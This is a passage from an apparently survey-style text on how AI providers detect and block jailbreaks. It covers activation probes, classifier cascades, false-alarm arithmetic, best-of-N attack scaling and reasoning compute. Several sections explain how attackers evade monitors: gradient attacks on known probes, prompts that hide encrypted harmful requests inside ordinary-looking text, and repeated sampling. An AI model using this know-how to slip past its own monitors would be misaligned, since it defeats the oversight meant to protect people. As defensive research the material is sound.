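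The final design replaces it with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's activations from every layer and converts it into a probability of harm. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters.

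Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. If two exchanges open with the same words and only one leads to harmful instructions, ordinary training would teach the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm. That estimate would suit FUDGE, but a detector that stops replies should react only when the harm appears.

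Cunningham and colleagues changed the method to average the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't raise the alarm. They also weighted the error at each position by the exponential of its score, so the error at a position scoring 3 counts about 400 times as much as the error at one scoring −3. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it reacts strongly later. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm dominates the total error, so training strongly lowers that score.

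The test of the probe used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Each detector was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4%, lower than against the small classifier and close to the rate against a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

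The probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the threshold is 0 and a well-disguised attack gets −2 from the classifier but 3 from the probe. The combined score is 0.75, so the system stops the reply. In tests, this combination beat either detector alone, as well as a pair of text classifiers that takes more compute to run. In the finished system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the text classifier. The system then stops the reply if the combined score is above the threshold.

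Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. That may be true only when the attacker doesn't have access to the probe. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), an attack built with full access to a probe reduced the probe's detection rate from 100% to 47.5%. The same attack reduced a separate text classifier's detection rate only from 62.5% to 60%, which is a good reason to use both.

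### What the red-teamers found

For each version, Cunningham and colleagues gave outside red-teamers eight questions about weapons and offered up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, for a jailbreak that worked on all of them. Language models graded the answers against checklists based on what an unguarded model would say. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score, and an attack that got more than five such answers counted as a high-risk vulnerability. The table gives computing cost relative to the old pair of classifiers:

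| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computation. The final system uses about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

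Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05%, measured on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, with the original 2025 system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the drop must come from something other than the new architecture, such as better training or different traffic. The two intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

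The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop, and none that got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up between three and four vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. But the later testers also got sample questions and grading checklists, which should have made their work easier.

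The lack of a universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bounty participants found none for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The results therefore suggest that the final system is hard to break, but not that breaking it is impossible.

### Following a reply as it develops

Detectors that read activations can also work without any training. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through a model and recorded where the activations lay in eight of its layers. This gave them a harmless region and a harmful region. For each token of a reply, their program then computes:

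risk = distance from the harmless region − distance from the harmful region

A token at distance 3 from the harmless region and 8 from the harmful one has a risk of 3 − 8 = −5. If the reply drifts until the distances are 9 and 4, the risk rises to 5. The program smooths these scores over several tokens and all eight layers. If the smoothed score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the program pauses the reply and has a language model, by default the one writing the reply, judge the text so far. If the judge finds the text harmful, the reply ends. Otherwise the program resets the score and the reply continues.

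The activations for jailbreak prompts started out close to those for harmless ones, the same problem Zhao and colleagues saw in conditional activation steering. But as the model wrote a harmful answer, its activations moved steadily toward the harmful region. This took more than 37 tokens on Llama 2 and happened almost at once on Vicuna. A detector that checks activations once the reply has begun can therefore catch attacks that look harmless in the prompt.

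Across 12 types of attack, TrajGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 52% to 2% on Llama 2, from 57% to 4% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 75% to 10% on Mistral 7B and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna. Both the monitoring and the judge were necessary. Without the judge, false alarms rose by 18.4 percentage points instead of 1. When the judge had to check every 40 tokens because there was no monitoring, the average delay per reply rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds. The full system called the judge only about six times per 100 ordinary requests.

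Much of that protection is available by simpler means. Qwen3Guard, an open text classifier, held the average attack success rate to between 7% and 9%, even though Liu and colleagues let it read only the prompts. TrajGuard's advantage was clearer in usability. On Vicuna, it added 1.5 percentage points to false refusals on XSTest, compared with 12.4 for Qwen3Guard, and 5.2 milliseconds per token compared with 42.8. (Vicuna already refused 37% of those harmless questions on its own.)

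Stopping a reply midway also means the model has already written part of it. TrajGuard usually stopped the reply after 18 to 33 tokens, but for one type of attack it took an average of 86, enough for several sentences. A provider that shows text as the model writes it would have to hold back the latest part until the detector had caught up.

### Probes in Gemini

Google has also put probes into its products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to recognize because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. The probes read only what the user sends, not the model's replies.

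Long prompts caused the most trouble. Suppose a prompt has 100,000 tokens, and a probe gives a score of 5 to each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request and −1 to each of the others. The average is −0.99, so a probe that averages over the whole prompt misses the request. A probe that takes the highest score would catch it, but a long prompt gives that probe more chances to flag something harmless. One such probe wrongly flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues compromised by taking a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and using the highest of these averages.

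| Detector | Harmless coding requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Averaging probe | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |

The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the Gemini classifier. As at Anthropic, a cascade worked best: the probe decided the clear cases and sent only the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlapped. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against adaptive attacks.

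### When most alarms are false

When tuning their probes, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 54 is real.

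Bayes' rule gives the same result. A flag is 0.95 / 0.0005 = 1,900 times as likely on a harmful exchange as on a harmless one. That is strong evidence, but it multiplies odds that start at 1 to 99,999, and so raises them only to about 1 to 53. With the same 95% detection rate, other rates of false alarm would give:

| Harmless exchanges flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
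| 0.7% | 70,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the provider responds to an alarm. If it only stops the reply, one harmless exchange in 2,000 fails, and the user can rephrase the request or try another model. If it closes the account, 98% of the users it punishes did nothing harmful. If employees review each alarm for five minutes, they need about 425 hours to find 95 harmful exchanges. A second, more accurate detector is cheaper than those employees, which is another reason to use a cascade.

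False alarms also add up when a model works as an agent on a task with many steps. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that, if errors are independent, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps would interrupt 40% of harmless ten-step tasks. By the same arithmetic, a rate of 0.05% would interrupt 39% of harmless thousand-step tasks.

Researchers often summarize a detector by how well it ranks cases, which can hide this problem. Gao tested a probe on an agent that had read malicious instructions planted in its data. The probe gave a harmful attempt a higher score than a harmless one about 92% of the time. But with its threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of the test cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that included a harmful attempt. The sample is small, but the result shows why a provider needs to know the detection rate at the false alarm rate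 it can accept.

That detection rate is also harder to measure than the false alarm rate. Gao gives a formula for the minimum number of independent harmless cases needed to set a threshold with 95% confidence. The minimum is 59 for a false alarm rate of 5%, and works out to about 6,000 for 0.05%, which a large provider can collect in minutes. But if only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, real traffic provides few harmful examples. A detection rate such as 95% therefore has to be estimated mostly from red-teaming, and the estimate holds only if real attackers behave like the testers.

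### Who gets to see the score

Mathematically, the symmetry argument applies to detection too. A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space, just as a steering vector does. Someone with both the model and the probe could push the activations away from that direction, or compute a gradient to find changes to a prompt that would lower the probe's score.

A provider can keep a detector's score on its own computers, whereas a defender's steering changes the reply and so reaches the user in some form. An attacker who controls only the prompt can't calculate the score's gradient or reverse its sign, and may not even learn that the detector flagged the exchange.

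The provider gets the full benefit of watching the whole exchange only if it monitors silently, letting the reply through and acting later. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, point out that an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector is no more likely to evade it on a later try than on the first. But by the time the provider acts, the attacker already has the harmful answer. Silent monitoring therefore works much better against problems such as spam, where closing the account still prevents most of the harm, than against requests for weapon instructions, where one good answer may be all the attacker needs.

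Secrecy also fails if the attacker can get a copy of the detector. Many companies use open classifiers, so attackers can run their own copy and search for a prompt that evades it before they send anything to the provider. Aremu and colleagues tested such attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model, with each detector set to flag 1% of harmless replies. The attacks evaded two open classifiers and an ordinary probe at least 79% of the time.

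Their alternative resembles a text watermark, but is hidden in the model's activations. The provider picks a random direction as its secret key and fine-tunes the model so that its activations move toward that direction when it writes something harmful, and away from it otherwise. To check a reply, the provider measures the cosine similarity between the activations and the key. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can only practice on a copy with a different key. This cut the evasion rate by more than half, which supports keeping a detector secret. But this detector is too weak to rely on, since it missed between 34% and 68% of the harmful replies from attacks that made no attempt to evade it.

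### What a refusal gives away

A provider that blocks harmful replies has to let the user see that it has done so. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier stops Claude partway through a reply, developers receive the text up to that point, a code that marks the stop as a refusal, a category such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation.

An attacker can tell from the code whether the classifier stopped the reply or Claude refused, since Claude's refusals arrive as ordinary text, and so knows which defense to work on. The category identifies the policy the classifier applied, and the length of the partial reply roughly indicates when the classifier reacted. But the attacker doesn't see the score. Two rejected prompts look the same even if one barely crossed the threshold and the other was far over it, whereas a gradient would show which was closer to passing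 and how to improve it.

The provider could withhold the category and the explanation, but harmless users would lose more than attackers. In the base-rate example, 98% of the people who see a refusal have done nothing wrong, and the details help them fix the problem. Anthropic advises developers to send a refused request to another Claude model and to track refusals in case their own prompts are at fault.

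The provider also gets information from the exchange. An attacker who tests many wordings on one account accumulates flags, while an ordinary user with 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of getting any. Several flags together can therefore be good evidence of an attack, even if each means little alone, unless the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts.

### Prompts that no fast filter can recognize

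Detectors are practical only if they use much less compute than the model they monitor. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the worst case this gap in compute makes filtering impossible. Its main theorem is about filters that read only the prompt. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, the paper constructs a model and a set of harmful prompts that cannot be distinguished from the harmless ones by any filter much faster than the model.

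The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but slow to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The best-known kind uses repeated squaring. The solver squares a number, keeps only the remainder after dividing by n (the product of two secret primes), and repeats these steps on the result a fixed number of times.

Suppose n is 77, the starting number is 2 and the puzzle requires ten squarings. The results modulo 77 are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024, but only the remainder after dividing that exponent by 6 × 10 = 60 matters. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to find the shortcut from n alone in a reasonable time.

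In the proof, the sender uses the answer to such a puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random digits. The sender then has a language model write a harmless prompt, using those digits in place of the random numbers that normally decide which token to draw. The result reads like any other harmless prompt and has the same statistics. The model that Ball and colleagues construct recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without the time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an ordinary harmless one.

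In a stronger version of the theorem, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can recognize the harmful prompts, even if it has more computing power than the model. This version assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A similar result covers filters that read the model's outputs, including filters more powerful than the model. In that case, the harmful content is inside a puzzle that would take both the filter and the model too long to solve. Nobody has proved that such functions or puzzles exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on similar assumptions.

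### How much the worst case matters

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived. No ordinary chatbot searches its prompts for hidden digits or performs millions of squarings before it answers. Their theorem rules out a filter that works for every possible model, but it leaves open whether one could work for a particular model such as Claude or Gemini. The worst case is more relevant to a company that runs a model from a source it doesn't trust, since someone could have trained that model to respond to hidden instructions.

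A milder form of the problem does occur whenever a model understands something that its filter doesn't. In tests by Liu and colleagues, attacks written in cipher succeeded 29% of the time on average. Filtering the prompts with Llama Guard 3, an open classifier, left the rate at 29% because the filter couldn't read the cipher, though the models sometimes could. TrajGuard, which follows the models' activations, cut the rate to 14%.

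Probes avoid the assumption behind the main theorem because they don't have to repeat the model's work. Gao proves that activations contain no information beyond the text the model has read. The model computes them from that text by a fixed calculation, so an observer with unlimited computing could work out everything in them. They give the provider the result of a calculation the model has already done. In Ball and colleagues' construction, a fast filter fails because it can't do enough computation to solve the puzzle. But the model does solve it, and must represent the decrypted request somewhere to obey it. A probe could look for the request there with almost no extra computation. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals.

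This is also a reason to put a probe at the front of a cascade. The more compute-intensive classifier checks only what the first stage passes on, so if the first stage is a small text filter, an attack the filter can't interpret never reaches the classifier.

No theorem guarantees that a probe will succeed, however. The model might represent the decrypted request in a form that a simple weighted sum can't detect, or one unlike anything in the probe's training data. It may also not represent some harms at all. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients. If the model has not inferred what the plan would do, its activations may contain no sign of the harm.

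## Who gains from more computing and repeated attempts?

An attacker who has no control over a model's decoding can still improve their chances of success by resending the same request. A provider can improve its own chances by using more computing on each reply, but the two approaches require very different amounts of resources.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

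1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently has a probability p of 0.001 of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 1% for 10 attempts, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. A test with one attempt per request would probably record an attack success rate of zero for such a model. A defense that makes p ten times smaller doesn't stop a patient attacker, who can get about the same chance of success by making ten times as many attempts.

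The formula suits an attacker who needs one harmful answer and can recognize it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if every attempt works. Under this measure, repetition lowers the success rate. For example, an attack that works 90% of the time works ten times in a row only 35% of the time. This measure better fits someone who needs ten correct answers and can't check any of them.

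Repetition can mislead testers as well. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, and each request is tried 1,000 times, about 63% of requests will seem to have produced a harmful answer, even if the model refused every time.

### Easy requests and hard ones

In practice, attempts at different requests don't share one value of p, because a model refuses some requests much more reliably than others. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to any harmful request 1% of the time. Model B does so 10% of the time for half of the requests and 0.01% of the time for the other half. The share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer is then:

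| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 33% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 55% |

Model B looks worse in a short test but better in a long one. If model B has refused a request 100 times, the request is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and another 100 attempts will probably fail too.

The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of attempts grows. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse with a single attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a similar reversal and argues that success rates are easier to interpret when presented with failure rates for several numbers of attempts.

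### How success grows

Feng and colleagues assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that survive without a harmful answer then falls as a power law:

share surviving N attempts = share surviving n attempts × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. If 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 10% survive 1,000 attempts and 5% survive 10,000, so each halving costs the attacker ten times as many attempts. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow quickly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

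Researchers used 100 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests to predict the success rate after 1,000. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the average error was 1.7 percentage points. A simpler estimate, which uses each request's measured success rate, was off by 12.0 points. It is too low because it treats a request that never succeeded in 100 attempts as one that never will. A provider can therefore estimate its exposure to persistent attackers from a fairly short test.

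In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found the same slow growth when they sent harmful requests without an added attack. A strong attack on a weak model made the surviving share fall much faster, while a stronger commercial model kept to the power law even under attack. Their formula for k attempts covers both cases:

surviving share ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

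C and ν are constants that depend on the model and the requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the attack gives even the safest request a 1% chance of a harmful answer, μ is about 0.01. At most 37% of requests can then go 100 attempts without a harmful answer, and at most 0.004% can go 1,000.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both parts of this account. Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests and found that the exponent of the supposed power law rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. The exponential decline may come from the size of the test set. Once nearly every request has produced a harmful answer, the curve depends only on the hardest request, and the chance that a single request has not yet produced a harmful answer always falls exponentially with the number of attempts.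 When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests, the curves for smaller subsets became exponential after fewer attempts, as this explanation predicts.

Biroli instead assumes that the logarithm of each request's chance of success follows a bell curve. Predictions from 100 attempts were then off by a factor of about 1.2 on two models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for Feng and colleagues' method. The absolute rates are much less reliable than the shape of the curve. When people checked one model's replies, only 14% of those flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. With stricter labels, as many as 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful answer. The models had 3 to 9 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier systems.

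A wide spread in difficulty between requests, as with model B in the table, makes a model weaker against a few attempts and stronger against thousands. A provider that can limit attempts gains most from fixing the requests on which the model's defenses fail most easily. The developer of an open-weight model can't limit attempts, so it should care more about how hard it is to get the model to comply with the most dangerous requests.

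An attacker can also use computing to make better attempts. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* reports that success rises with the attacker's computing and then levels off. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models and found that more capable models were better attackers, but that success dropped sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so this drop should give frontier providers some protection from attackers who rely on open models.

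### When every attempt can end the account

A provider can also make attempts run out. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads the provider to close the account with probability b. The chance of a success before the account closes is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With p at 0.001 and b at 1%, an account's chance of success is 9%, however many requests the attacker is willing to send. With b at 50%, the chance is 0.2%, so an attacker would need about 500 accounts, on average, for one success. The attacker is then limited by accounts rather than computing. The provider can raise b only as far as it is willing to close the accounts of harmless users, who make up most of those a detector flags when attacks are rare. For someone running downloaded weights, b is zero and the original formula applies.

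### Does longer reasoning help the defender?

A provider usually doesn't know in advance which requests are harmful, so it has to apply any extra computing to nearly all of them. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful and the provider draws 16 replies to each request instead of one, it generates 15,000 extra replies for every harmful request. The attacker needs computing only for their own attempts. Longer reasoning is a better use of the provider's extra computing because it also improves ordinary answers.

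In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI varied how much two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering, without extra training against the attacks. In one group of tests, the models solved arithmetic problems and were told to ignore an accompanying passage meant to make them answer wrongly. In another, they answered questions using web pages that contained planted instructions. For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attacks' success rate usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned more. It sometimes rose at first, apparently because a model that reasoned very little couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either.

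For harmful requests, more reasoning helped against a collection of 35 known jailbreaks but not against an automated attacker that could reword each request. That attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the requests. Many sought information with both harmless and harmful uses, and once the attacker had removed the stated bad intent, answering might no longer break the model's rules.

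They also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview without telling them how much it was reasoning. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each of five levels, and the researchers then tried 80 prompts from the other levels:

| Reasoning level | Lowest | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

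With only 20 successes per level, the differences among the middle three levels are too small to mean much. The number of attempts roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest, which is a modest obstacle for an attacker who can automate them.

Models can also reason too little or too much. Some attacks got the models to reason less, and replies with unusually long reasoning were more likely than typical ones to contain what the attacker wanted. A provider can watch for both, since it sees how long the model reasons.

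Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models, with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest. But more reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

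Wu and colleagues then counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained harmful material, even if the answer didn't. By that measure, longer reasoning made the models less safe, and refusals of harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. As with repeated attempts, each additional token is another chance for something harmful to appear. Providers that hide the reasoning avoid most of this problem, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning.

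### What the model needs beforehand

Zaremba and colleagues also found that reasoning did little against images that an attacker had altered to fool a model. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note that the attack success rate on one set of such images fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning. They propose the "Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis", or RICH, which holds that extra computing helps more when the attacked input resembles what the model saw in training, since a model can't apply a safety instruction to an input it misreads.

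To test this, they compared three models that read images: one with no training on attacked images, one with light training and one with heavy training. They added a defensive instruction to the prompt and repeated it up to five times, as a crude way of using more computing. They counted how many rounds of adjustment an attacker with full access to the model needed to succeed. For the heavily trained model, the average rose from 25 rounds without the instruction to 63 with five copies. For the untrained model, it rose only from 6.2 to 7.4. When the attacker could make only smaller changes to the image, the lightly trained model also improved, from 19 rounds to 27.

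Their test with real step-by-step reasoning is weaker evidence. On 200 attacked images, reasoning improved accuracy by 9.5 and 11 points in the two trained models and by 6.5 points in the untrained one. They count only the first two gains as significant, but the 9.5-point and 6.5-point gains differ by just six images. The hypothesis is plausible for text too, but these experiments used images and mostly small models.

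### Is the decision made before the thinking starts?

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open reasoning models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a probe to predict whether the model would refuse from the activations at the first token of its reasoning. The probe was right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and other replies weighted equally. A similar classifier given only the token itself did little better than chance, so the probe was using information in the activations beyond the identity of the token.

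Early prediction could be possible only because most requests are easy to judge, so Ri and colleagues kept the first 20% of a model's reasoning and had the model continue from there several times. The continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts appeared to change direction at least once, for example from refusing to helping, but 71% to 92% of those changes had no measurable effect on the outcome.

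Turning reasoning on or off left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it did change, no model improved on both error rates. Three models answered more requests of both kinds, and the fourth refused more of both.

Defenses that add safety reminders to the reasoning had a similar problem. One of them puts a short reminder at the start:

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
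|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9%, 68.2% | 6.0%, 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6%, 30.7% | 21.2%, 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3%, 31.9% | 38.5%, 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5%, 22.5% | 44.9%, 48.8% |

On Olmo, the reminder multiplied the odds of refusal by about 5.4 for harmful requests and 3.6 for harmless ones. On Phi-4, it multiplied them by 1.9 and 4.1, so it affected harmless requests more. The reminder's effect is close to that of a fixed refusal vector, except that it comes from words in the reasoning. The rates are high partly because Ri and colleagues chose difficult requests on purpose.

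These results are compatible with OpenAI's. Reasoning helps a model follow a clear rule, such as ignoring instructions in a web page, when it is given the rule. It helps much less with deciding whether a request is harmful, the decision most jailbreaks target.

### When the defender's search backfires

Best-of-N lets a provider use extra computing to search for a better reply, but the result depends on how accurately the replies are scored. A reply can score highest because it is good or because the scoring model overrates it. As N grows, the search finds more of the replies with the largest scoring errors. If the score is meant to measure safety, the selected reply may be the one whose safety the model overrates most.

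*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, by Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), shows that a provider that uses a safety filter can still return unsafe replies. In their setup, the provider draws N replies, discards those that the filter rejects and returns the remaining reply that a reward model rates highest. They call it "safety hacking" when the returned reply has passed the filter but is unsafe.

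In a simulation, 39% of replies were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe but passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The safe replies had a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model's errors were typically about 0.2 for safe replies and 1.0 for unsafe ones. With one draw, 2.3% of the replies that passed were unsafe, but with 8,192 draws the provider chose an unsafe reply 99.96% of the time.

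About 3,200 of those draws are safe replies that pass the filter, and the highest score among them is around 1.5. Only about 80 unsafe replies pass, but their scores vary so much that the highest is about 2.6. The reward model therefore picks that unsafe reply, although its true quality is much lower.

Wachi and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability of safety hacking. For any score t, let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let b be the same chance for an unsafe draw. Then:

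probability of safety hacking ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

The right-hand side is the chance that no safe reply scores above t while at least one unsafe reply does. If no safe reply can score above t and b is 1%, the limit is 63% for 100 draws and 99% for 500. The calculation is the same as for repeated attempts by an attacker, except that here the provider makes the attempts for the attacker.

The probability of selecting an unsafe reply approaches 1 as the number of draws, N, grows if unsafe replies that pass the filter are more likely than safe ones to get extremely high scores. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model are accurate on average. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe reply, 3,000 draws are enough to select such a reply 95% of the time.

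Real models showed a much smaller effect. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 replies from Qwen2.5 7B to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used another classifier to judge the winner chosen by a reward model. With one reward model, the share of unsafe winners rose from 9.1% for one draw to 13.4% for 256. With another, it fell to 6.8%. In both cases, only 1.6% of winners were unsafe because no safe reply was available. The difference came from how the reward models ranked the same candidates, so a provider should test its filter and reward model together with the number of draws it plans to use.

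One remedy is to limit how strongly the selection favors high scores. Wachi and colleagues propose picking among the filtered replies at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, and prove an upper bound on safety hacking that doesn't grow with N. But this method can't detect unsafe replies that the filter let through. With the second reward model, it did slightly worse than plain best-of-N, at 8.7%. Keeping N small also helps, since best-of-N can't make any group of replies more than N times as likely. If 2.5% of the replies that pass the filter are unsafe, best-of-4 selects one at most 10% of the time.

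### Who moves last?

Attackers can study a published defense for as long as they like, while its design stays fixed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses with attacks adapted to each, and most failed more than 90% of the time. The steering defenses described earlier, such as TERM and AlphaSteer, faced mainly standard attacks, so their results probably overstate how well they would hold up against adapted ones.

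Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defense can fail, so they assume that the attacker knows its design and has plenty of computing power. Security researchers usually assume this because secrets leak and attackers' budgets are hard to predict. But a provider also needs to know how much work an attack takes. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's latest classifiers and found one serious vulnerability. If the provider fixes such a flaw within a day, attackers have to start searching again.

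A provider has options that a published design lacks. It can update its detectors without telling anyone, keep their details and scores private, and close the accounts of users who seem to be searching for a weakness. Adaptive attacks need feedback from many attempts, and each attempt on a hosted model gives the provider a chance to notice the attack.

These advantages depend on the provider noticing the attack, and the provider can't take back an answer it has already given. A fix may also work only against the attack that prompted it. Zaremba and colleagues compare the usual cycle of training against known jailbreaks to "whack-a-mole". The developer of an open-weight model can release an improved version, but attackers can keep the old one and continue testing it on their own computers.

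## Can a model be trained to resist steering?

Once people run a model on their own computers, its only protection against steering is what training has put into the weights. Data filtering removes knowledge and tamper-resistant training prepares a model to resist fine-tuning, but neither trains it to keep refusing when someone steers it. Ordinary safety training doesn't help much either, because it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

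### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B before and after safety training. They had a jailbroken model write harmful answers to 330 requests, then measured the KL divergence between the predictions of each model's two versions at every token of those answers. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the original would have.

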